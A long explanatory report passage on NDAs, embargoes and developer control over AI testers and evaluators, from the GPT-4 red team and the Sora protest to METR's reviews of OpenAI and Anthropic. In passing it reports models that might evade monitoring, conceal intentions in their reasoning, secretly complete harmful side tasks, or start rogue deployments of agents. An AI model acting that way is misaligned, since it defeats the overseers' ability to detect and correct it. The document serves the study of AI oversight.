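He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, telling them that GPT-4 seemed safe enough but GPT-5 might not be. They suggested he speak to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

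A fellow red-teamer whom Labenz had also consulted then told OpenAI about the conversation. According to Labenz, the company called him to a video meeting, said "We've heard you're talking to people outside of OpenAI", and removed him from the red team. He says that OpenAI's staff told the board member not to trust him, and that the board member thanked him and took over the matter internally.

This account comes from Labenz, including the words he attributes to OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have published its own version. But by his account, OpenAI's stated reason was true, because he had discussed an unreleased model with people outside the company. It's unclear what confidentiality terms he had accepted, but a clause like those in OpenAI's published contracts would probably have covered what he told his friends.

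The conversation with the board member is much harder to call a leak, because directors are part of the company and their job is to supervise it. If OpenAI had removed Labenz only for that conversation, it would have been punishing a tester for reporting a safety concern to the people responsible for overseeing safety. But he spoke to his friends first, and nobody can tell from the available evidence which conversation bothered OpenAI more. A contract could have prevented some of the trouble by naming someone outside the testing team to hear red-teamers' concerns.

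Labenz published his account on November 22, 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that later rebroadcast it on its podcast. This was days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and about eight months after GPT-4's release. Labenz had kept quiet partly to avoid publicizing criminal uses of the model and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He thought this would no longer be a concern while everyone was trying to work out what had happened at the company.

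He is not especially hostile to OpenAI. The same essay praises its products and much of its later safety work. The company doesn't seem to have shut him out completely. Its president, Greg Brockman, later messaged him after he posted about weaknesses in another model.

### The Sora protest

On November 26, 2024, a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. They set up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could type a description and get a video of up to ten seconds. The developer Tibor Blaho found that the page sent each request to OpenAI's servers using login details stored in its code, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

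The artists had shared their access to Sora, not the model itself, though many headlines called this a leak of Sora. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out that losing the model's code and weights would have been far more damaging. OpenAI could turn off the access, which it did after about three hours, but nobody could have recalled leaked code and weights. By then people had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the organizers.

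OpenAI paused access for every artist in the program, including those not involved in the protest. It released Sora to paying ChatGPT customers less than two weeks later, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported.

Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the open letter that accompanied the page, that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They believed it was instead luring them into "art washing", using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A competition would select a few artists, who would receive "minimal compensation" and have their films screened by OpenAI. They also wrote that "every output needs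 to be approved by the OpenAI team before sharing".

The letter put the number of testers at about 300. The group behind the protest had around 20 members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, which relayed a Washington Post report. The letter carries 17 names, some of them belonging to duos or collectives, and mentions other testers who stayed anonymous. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, said only that the group included at least two members of the program. The protesters therefore made up between 1% and 7% of Sora's testers. More than 630 people had signed the letter by the next morning, according to Quartz, but anyone could sign it, so the total doesn't show what other testers thought.

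### Which claims OpenAI disputed

OpenAI's spokespeople told several outlets that hundreds of artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to work on first, that participation was voluntary, and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. They said OpenAI had been glad to offer free access and would keep supporting artists through grants and events. The company also told The Decoder that artists' only duties were to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development.

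In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), published three days after Sora's release, another tester, an artist, wrote that he shared many of the letter's views but found OpenAI's conditions "more than fair".

| Claim in the open letter | OpenAI's response | The artist in Domus |
|---|---|---|
| Artists tested Sora without pay | Did not dispute it; replied that access was free and participation voluntary | Agrees that the main reward was free access, and had no duty to report bugs |
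| A competition chose whose films OpenAI would screen, for little money | Did not address it | Entered the contest voluntarily; prizes were about $1,500, which he calls low |
| OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist shared it | Did not address it directly, but listed only two duties | Was free to publish his work if he respected intellectual property rights |
| The program was mostly publicity | Replied that artists had shaped features and safeguards | Had no duty to promote OpenAI, and would have refused one |

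The two testers give conflicting accounts of approval, and this matters more than the other disagreements because it concerns what artists could publish. OpenAI may have treated videos from an unreleased model as confidential and approved them one at a time. An artist who had to email a clip to OpenAI and wait for an answer would naturally call that an approval requirement, while the company could regard it as part of the duty of confidentiality. OpenAI may also have relaxed the rule as the launch approached, or given some artists better terms than others.

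The text of the NDA would probably settle the question, but neither side has published it. Data Phoenix noted that OpenAI left both "responsible use" and "confidential information" undefined. Artnet asked the protesters whether OpenAI had the legal right to stop them sharing their videos, and whether they feared repercussions. They declined to answer and referred Artnet to their letter.

The publicity claim is partly right. OpenAI had posted a page of early users' praise, including from the creative director Josephine Miller, who said Sora had "opened up the potential to bring to life ideas" she had held for years. After the protest, the company held exclusive promotional screenings of artists' films for industry executives, according to Cizek and anlen, who write an AI column for Documentary magazine. But a program can produce both publicity and useful feedback, and the protesters did not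 show that OpenAI ignored what artists told it.

Some coverage overstated the letter's accusations against OpenAI. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported that the group accused the company of forcing testers to share only positive feedback. The artists wrote in the letter that OpenAI had "lured" them, but they did not mention a ban on criticism. But the NDA could have had a similar effect until launch if it treated Sora's faults as confidential.

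The protesters also wrote that they were not OpenAI's "training data". Elwes later said that the company was using artists' "engagement data and creativity" to improve the model. OpenAI confirmed in its statement that it learned from the artists, but that could mean only that its staff read their comments. Nobody has shown whether it trained Sora on their prompts or videos.

### Whether free access makes it fair

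OpenAI's point that participation was voluntary does not answer the complaint about pay, because people can choose to do unpaid work, as food bank volunteers do. Its point that artists had no duty to report anything is stronger, because someone who uses a free tool to make their own film is mostly working for themselves, even if the toolmaker learns something from it.

But artists who did report bugs were doing work that OpenAI pays other people to do. It pays members of its Red Teaming Network and offers pay to the outside organizations that evaluate its models. The Sora artists said that OpenAI had promised to make them red-teamers too. OpenAI had publicly described the two roles as separate. According to Quartz, it planned to give red-teamers access so that they could look for harms, and to give artists, designers and filmmakers access so that it could learn how to make the model more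 useful. That distinction makes sense for artists who only made films, but much less for any who looked for ways around Sora's filters and reported them to OpenAI.

OpenAI's treatment of red-teamers was not entirely consistent either. Labenz heard that others on the GPT-4 red team earned $100 an hour, perhaps up to a cap. Nobody at OpenAI mentioned this to him, he never asked, and he was not paid. At that rate, two months of 80-hour weeks, or roughly 700 hours, would have come to about $70,000 without a cap.

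The access also had monetary value. When Sora went on sale, the full version came with a $200-a-month subscription, according to Domus. At the rate Labenz heard about, two hours of a tester's work each month would have been worth about as much as that subscription.

This comparison probably undervalues the access for a commercial filmmaker, who could learn the tool months before any competitor. The artist in Domus considered this head start a large part of the bargain, along with travel paid for by OpenAI and publicity from exhibiting with other talented artists. But the access was worth much less to an artist who could not show anyone the results. The disputes over pay and approval are connected because an artist compensated with publicity needs permission to show the work.

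OpenAI also gave money to some participants. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* reported that the company had funded some projects, including the Tribeca Film Festival's program of Sora shorts. Grants like these do not pay the other testers for their time.

The artist Boucher (2024) wondered why the protesters had signed up. He argued that they must have known what kind of agreement it was, and that software companies routinely benefit from their users' unpaid work. He still wanted companies to find ways to pay artists who help build these tools.

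His question is fair, especially when put to those who used Sora for months before objecting. However, an applicant to a secret program can't easily ask earlier testers what it is like, and the protesters complained partly that the program differed from what OpenAI had promised. Without the invitation and the contract, it is hard to judge whether, or how badly, OpenAI misled them. "Unpaid labor" seems a reasonable description of the bug reports and safety tests that OpenAI asked for, but not of every video an artist chose to make.

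### Reviewers who had to wait for the launch

Writers and software developers who preview a model usually agree to an embargo, a milder restriction that bars them from publishing anything before a set time. Many products come with embargoes, which can help readers because a reviewer who has had two weeks with a model will normally write something more useful than one racing to publish first.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, had access to GPT-5 for two weeks before its release on August 7, 2025. On launch day, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI had invited him to its headquarters for a "preview event" and required him to sign an NDA and a video release waiver. He signed the NDA without knowing which model he would see, though he suspected it would be GPT-5 or OpenAI's forthcoming open-weight models.

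The four other developers who attended were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. OpenAI paid for a couple of hours of their time, during which a camera crew filmed them trying the model. OpenAI posted the video when GPT-5 came out.

Until then, Willison could not tell his readers that GPT-5 had become his main model for daily work, that he thought it rarely made mistakes, or what it would cost. The NDA presumably covered the event too. If he wrote about rival models in those two weeks, he knew what they would soon be competing with but could not say so. This was a small burden and it ended on a known occasion, whereas members of the Red Teaming Network may have no date on which their restrictions end.

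OpenAI paid five developers for a couple of hours of filming that it could use as publicity, less than a year after it had defended giving the Sora artists free access but no payment. The developers agreed to specific work for a set period, which is easier to price than an artist's open-ended use of a tool. The payment was for the filming, and Willison (2025) had stated that June that he accepts no money for writing about particular topics. He lists his income and sponsors for readers to check.

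Other companies have offered Willison different terms. In posts collected under the label "disclosures", Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners, but not for his time, when it previewed a coding tool to him in September 2025. Nvidia sent him a small AI computer on condition that he observe an embargo date. It did not ask for any say over his review, and he wrote that he would not have agreed to that. Anthropic let him use the web version of its coding tool for a weekend before it launched in October 2025. He describes gifts and payments in more detail than confidentiality terms, and rarely says what an NDA contains.

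An embargoed review can also mislead without anyone lying. Browne was enthusiastic about GPT-5, but many users disliked it, and some accused him of being a shill. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he later said the released GPT-5 differed from the one he had tested. If so, his review may have been accurate about a model his viewers could not use. An embargo makes this more likely because reviewers judge an early version and publish their reviews when everyone else gets the final one.

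Birchtree's author suspected that taking part in the launch had also raised Browne's opinion of the model, although Browne denied it. The author admitted that he gets carried away at company events too. He advised against confident verdicts in the first few days with any new model. That advice probably applies even more to someone whom the developer has just paid and filmed.

### Who stays silent

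People who expect to need a developer again have good reason not to criticize it. Labenz is unusual in admitting that this affected him. The Sora protesters knew what they would lose by speaking out, and Elwes wrote that they gave up their access and any part in future OpenAI programs. A blogger or video maker who loses early access may have to publish a first impression on the day that competitors publish the results of two weeks of testing. A developer can discourage criticism this way without threatening anyone, and perhaps without intending to.

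NDAs also limit what testers with good things to say can share. André Allen Anjos, a musician who had access to Sora and did not join the protest, said that most of the artists were excited to be involved. But Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) reports that his NDA limited what he could tell reporters. OpenAI could have strengthened its defense by releasing all 300 artists from the NDA for a week so they could describe the terms.

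Without that, the split between supporters and critics is unknown. About 20 people protested. Anjos was more positive, as were the artist in Domus and the users OpenAI quoted. The opinions of well over 250 other testers never became public. They may have been content, indifferent, or as angry as the protesters but unwilling to risk a lawsuit. Anjos thought the protesters did not represent most artists in the program. He could be right, but he was under the same NDA and had probably not spoken to most of them.

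The company can choose which testers to quote before launch, so the first public opinions are likely to be favorable. Serious complaints tend to come later, or from someone willing to break the agreement. Tech.co, citing The Washington Post, reported that companies tightly control early testers' feedback and that harsh criticism rarely becomes public. Mild disappointment is probably the hardest reaction to find, because companies have no reason to advertise it and testers have too little reason to risk breaking the agreement over it.

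Tom's Guide argued that testers should save their criticism for the launch, when they can tell the full story and other people can check it. This is sensible for a video tool with annoying filters, but less so for red-teamers. A warning that a model is not ready is most useful before release, and red-teamers may still be under an NDA afterward.

Testers' complaints are also a poor guide to which terms matter most. The Sora artists objected to the lack of pay and to needing approval for their work, both of which they experienced directly. They would have seen no effect from clauses letting a developer use their suggestions forever or making them liable for a leak. The absence of complaints about such clauses does not mean that the contracts lacked them, or that the testers had noticed them before signing.

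## What evaluators' reports disclose about their terms

Artists and red-teamers who describe an NDA in public risk breaking it. Third-party evaluators can explain their terms more safely in the reports they publish with the developer's knowledge. The nonprofit METR seems to explain its terms more fully than any other evaluator. Its statements are the best public record of how evaluators' terms have changed, but they cover only one well-known organization, which developers have reason to treat well.

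### METR's first evaluations

METR started as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and published its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. It later said that it had done its early work with developers under NDA and without the access needed for a proper evaluation. It wanted to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the major developers and would speak up about anything seriously concerning.

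The belief was understandable, since people who hear that METR tested a model before release will assume that METR would have objected if the model were dangerous. But an evaluator under a strict NDA may not be able to object publicly, and one with poor access may miss the danger. In either case, the developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published model evaluations up to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' cooperation.

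METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. It also uses these for its own research and engineering, so losing them would hurt that work as well as its evaluations. METR could probably buy tokens, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model from a developer that had stopped cooperating.

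### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, agreed to keep secret OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning the funding. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support around the same time.

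Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, described the agreement on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch planned to check OpenAI's scores using material it had withheld from the company.

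A verbal promise is hard to prove and easy to interpret narrowly. A company could keep a promise not to train on the problems but still run ten versions of a model on them and develop the version that scored best, which would make the score less trustworthy. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but a written clause could have prohibited it by limiting the company to a final test.

Most early-access NDAs protect facts about an unreleased model, but Epoch's kept a conflict of interest secret. OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers, which few readers could have known when the company first announced its score.

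### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

When OpenAI gave METR sensitive information about GPT-5 in August 2025, METR agreed that its report would need review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR noted that none of the other reports on its website had needed this approval.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist";
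- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1.

An assurance checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm because an outsider can't easily check them. For example, METR needs to know whether the developer has trained the model to hide a dangerous ability or altered the written reasoning that METR sees.

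According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still lose the exact wording of the checklist. A developer's statement that "we know of no such training" is a weaker assurance than "we looked and found none", and a summary can easily obscure the difference.

OpenAI kept the right to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and reports of misbehavior inside OpenAI. METR warned that as training continues, models might simply get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that ruling this out takes deep access to internal systems, so ordinary pre-release testing cannot do it. METR did not get enough access to answer this question, which is one of the most important.

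Apollo Research and Irregular appear to have disclosed much less about their contracts. Some of what is known about how Apollo's findings are shared comes from METR. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card in May 2025. Yet when METR reviewed a report on the same model that August, it needed permission to talk with Apollo about its findings. Two evaluators that work for the same developer may be unable to discuss their findings with each other unless the developer agrees.

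### METR's judgment of Anthropic's redactions

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. It planned to redact parts of the public version. On August 20, it gave a small team at METR the full draft with the proposed redactions and asked the team to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential.

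METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions on four criteria:

1. **Scope.** What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification.** Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
3. **Balance.** Do Anthropic's legitimate reasons for secrecy outweigh what the public loses by not seeing the material?
4. **Materiality.** Do any of the redactions bear on METR's own disagreements with the report?

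METR was asked to use these criteria, presumably by Anthropic, so the company may have set the terms on which METR judged it. The criteria are still sensible. The last is especially useful, because even a small, well-justified redaction can remove the fact that a dispute depends on.

Anthropic removed details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the progress of some internal research. It marked every redaction in place. METR found the redactions accurately marked and justified on balance, which gives readers some assurance that Anthropic did not cut other passages without marking them.

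On METR's recommendation, Anthropic also summarized some redacted information that helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Anthropic did not publish the number, and METR agreed with that decision. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so readers have to trust both Anthropic's figure and METR's judgment.

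Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, and METR is not allowed to publish the answers. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outside readers could not have caught the mistake because the answer was confidential.

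METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

A mutual NDA required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding with Anthropic, like the one it described with OpenAI, that the company was checking for leaks of confidential information and not approving METR's conclusions.

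### The 2026 reviews

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR applied the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and accepted all five overall, with two reservations. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, and should have labeled another redaction "public safety and operational security" rather than just "public safety".

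METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included the facts that Anthropic had shared only in private messages. This is a fairly large gap, because a developer that omits an awkward fact from the report, instead of redacting it, leaves no visible mark in the text.

METR published some of these private facts. For example, Anthropic had told METR that there were methodological problems in its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR wrote that this made it slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. Anthropic could have blocked this passage but did not.

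Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto it entirely. It received the final drafts on March 4, 2026, and METR published on March 12, so the company took at most eight days. METR made one change, rephrasing a minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the published review, METR still judges that the changes were plausibly big enough to make the older model's good behavior weak evidence about the new one, but it doesn't give the facts behind that judgment.

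Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto much harder to use quietly, because people would have known to ask about a review that never appeared.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review because Anthropic had revised its report after reading METR's first draft. The updated review dropped 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. In October 2025, METR had published only the final version of a review, noting that significant issues had fallen from 6 to 3 since an earlier draft, and minor ones from 17 to 9. Developers deserve credit for fixing mistakes before publication, but readers who see only the final review can't learn what the mistakes were.

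In its harshest review, in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR again published both versions. It also drew on confidential information from an earlier review, so Anthropic evidently allowed it to carry at least some knowledge from one job to the next. By contrast, OpenAI's published confidentiality clause lets evaluators use OpenAI's confidential information only to perform services for the company.

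### The pilot with four companies

In February 2026, METR began a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.
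2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for permission. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The pilot suggests that companies can catch many factual errors if they have a week to read and comment, even without a right of approval. OpenAI has defended its own approval right partly as a way to catch such errors.

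The private reports made this arrangement possible. METR could discuss everything it had learned with the company concerned, and the company could then decide which facts were secret before METR wrote its public argument. Approving a fact did not give the company control over what METR concluded from it. METR reached a conclusion that a company would be unlikely to choose to announce: agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones.

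The companies could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it removed, without marking the gaps, several interesting details that supported its main claims.

This affects how to read METR's redaction statement, the note in which an evaluator tells readers whether material is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it. For the pilot, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report could still contain dozens of unmarked redactions. METR also decided what counted as important, and a reader with other concerns might disagree. For instance, someone choosing between Google and Meta as an employer might care which company an anonymous incident came from.

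#### Silent exit

Any company could leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public that it had left. Four companies appear in the report, but outsiders cannot tell whether another company took part and left.

Silent exits could seriously distort an industry-wide assessment. Suppose five companies join a similar exercise, and the evaluator finds that their monitoring systems miss 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60% of planted misbehavior. If the last company leaves, the average miss rate in the public report falls from 20% to 10%, and every company in it looks reasonably competent. The report's figures are all accurate, but it omits the 60% miss rate, which most needed attention.

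A company can also use its right to leave as leverage. If it disliked a passage during the approval stage, it could threaten to withdraw unless METR removed the passage, and METR could worry about this even without a threat. METR says it let companies leave silently because it depends on good working relationships with them. For the same reason, it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions.

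Letting companies withdraw without public disclosure was reasonable in a first attempt. Four competitors let the same outsider examine their unreleased models, and some of their lawyers might have refused if withdrawing meant public embarrassment. The justification weakens each time the exercise is repeated, because the companies know better what to expect. A compromise would be to let companies withdraw but publish how many did.

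#### The claims METR left out

METR admits it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A careful evaluator should drop such claims anyway. METR does not say whether it held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, which would be a problem. It attributes the omissions to its relationships with companies, which suggests it would have included at least some of these claims about a company it never expected to work with again. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

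As a reader commented under METR's summary, "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The pilot removed the companies' right to approve the public report, but METR still needed to be invited back. METR deserves credit for admitting this, since almost no one would have noticed the missing claims. It stands by its conclusions but describes the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

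### The veto Anthropic did not use

In March, METR wrote that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, with no general veto. The pilot's terms for its public report went further. But Anthropic had a full veto again in the fall, so the terms evidently depended on the job as well as the date.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed on October 20 that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review, but it made minor changes, including to the wording, in response to Anthropic's feedback.

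Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under older terms. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The reviewers did not have this access and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They expected different terms in the future. By November, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had redaction rights and METR could disclose whether the company had used them.

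Developers have made few known changes to METR's reports:

| METR's report | The developer's control | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Redactions to checklist details, reasoning extracts and context about an interim report |
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a mutual NDA | None |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Veto and redaction rights | METR rephrased one minor criticism |
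| The four-company pilot, 2026 | No approval right over the public report, but each company controlled its non-public facts | Redactions of non-public details, many of them unmarked |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, October 20, 2026 | Veto and redaction rights | Minor changes, but no redactions |

The vetoes may have had effects that the table does not show. A vetoed report could not appear in it, and a veto can affect a report before the developer sees it, because the evaluator knows that one sentence could lead the developer to block the whole report.

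Suppose an evaluator values publishing its report at 100 points, and adding one harsh but fair sentence would make the report worth 105. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the sentence would provoke a veto. If it includes the sentence, the expected value is 0.9 × 105, or 94.5, which is less than the 100 it gets by leaving the sentence out. More generally, if the report is worth *V* without the sentence, the sentence adds *s*, and the chance of provoking a veto is *p*, the evaluator should include the sentence only if

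(1 − *p*)(*V* + *s*) > *V*, which means *p* < *s* / (*V* + *s*).

With these numbers, the evaluator leaves the sentence out if the risk is above about 4.8%. The developer then approves the report without changes, and the evaluator truthfully states that there were no redactions.

If the developer can only redact, the worst outcome is that the developer removes the sentence and the rest of the report still comes out. The expected value of including the sentence is then 0.9 × 105 plus 0.1 × 100, or 104.5, so the evaluator should include it. If the evaluator can also tell readers about the redaction, the developer has to consider whether removing the sentence would look worse than leaving it in.

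A company's veto over a report also makes its feedback hard to interpret. If the company suggests a clearer phrase, the evaluator may accept it because it is better or because refusing seems unwise, and even the evaluator may not be sure which. The minor changes in October were probably as harmless as METR says, but readers can't check without seeing the earlier draft.

It is unclear how much any of this affected METR. Its March review bluntly criticized Anthropic's evidence, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR also withheld some claims from its pilot report, which no company could veto. Its need for future access may well have mattered more than the veto. A less established evaluator, with one client and no other source of access, would probably be more cautious about both the veto and future access.

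### What evaluators must keep secret

Evaluators get access like this only if developers trust them with secrets. METR published an outline of its confidentiality rules in February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR, and begins the names of documents and Slack channels with the level so that staff don't have to remember it. The rules cover information about METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as about the models.

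METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers evaluating the model can see what it writes. They work in a secret copy of METR's analysis code because changes to the shared version could reveal what they are testing.

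METR staff may not confirm that METR lacks access to a model. If METR told a reporter that it was not testing anything from three companies but declined to comment on a fourth, the reporter could infer that it was testing something from the fourth. METR therefore has to decline to comment on any of them, so outsiders can learn nothing from its silence. METR's list of easy mistakes also includes calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays, rooms with poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets about subjects staff may have inside knowledge of.

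New METR employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also runs background checks, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and encourages staff to report possible lapses.

Some of METR's rules limit what staff may say about AI companies in general. Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one model did better than another on METR's tests. Outside official statements, they should avoid broader claims, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. Listeners would reasonably assume that someone at METR knew about unreleased models, so a sweeping statement could reveal a secret even if the speaker meant it as a guess. The drawback is that some of the people who know most about unreleased models can't correct mistakes in the public debate about them.

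Restricting transcripts to a handful of METR staff also leaves fewer colleagues to check a result. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR had to keep the material within a small team before it could share it with the rest of its core staff. But keeping projects separate may have a legal advantage. OpenAI's two-year clause exempts research that people develop without access to the company's confidential information, and an evaluator that separates its projects will have some employees without that access.

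An organization that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from around the time of the four-company pilot. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They did not reach the data, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

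METR already restricted most logins to approved devices and controlled which programs could run on its computers, and it commissions security tests at least once a year. A university lab or a five-person nonprofit would struggle to match this. Developers have good reason to demand such protection before they share an unreleased model, but stricter demands reduce the number of organizations that can evaluate their models.

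## The 2026 dispute over who controls evaluators' reports

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators can study internal data and question staff, so they learn much more than someone who only sends prompts to a model. Some of what they learn would be valuable to rivals. The two companies were therefore sharing more confidential information with evaluators while also promising them more freedom to publish.

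### The September promises

After a wave of incidents in which AI models misbehaved, both companies reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Companies are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down unless somebody can check them. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did.

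Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

Both phrases are ambiguous about redaction. Editing usually includes cutting, so a reader could take Amodei to mean that Anthropic would cut nothing, but a company could argue that removing a trade secret is not editing. "Key findings" is also narrower than "reports", so an evaluator could publish every key finding and still have to leave out the evidence.

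Amodei modeled this on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought the comparison was badly wrong because a bank supervisor has the state's authority, whereas Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also considered METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

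### What the companies wanted in private

On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the discussions, who declined to be named because the matter was private. They said the companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed that both companies still wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least October 5, weeks after their public promises. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

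One of the people described two measures under discussion. The developer's employees would observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

Observation would make it harder to steal secrets, but it could also make interviews less candid. An engineer who thinks a safety test was sloppy will be less willing to say so to an evaluator if a colleague is in the room. The companies could reduce this problem by supervising evaluators when they use documents and computers, but not when they talk to staff.

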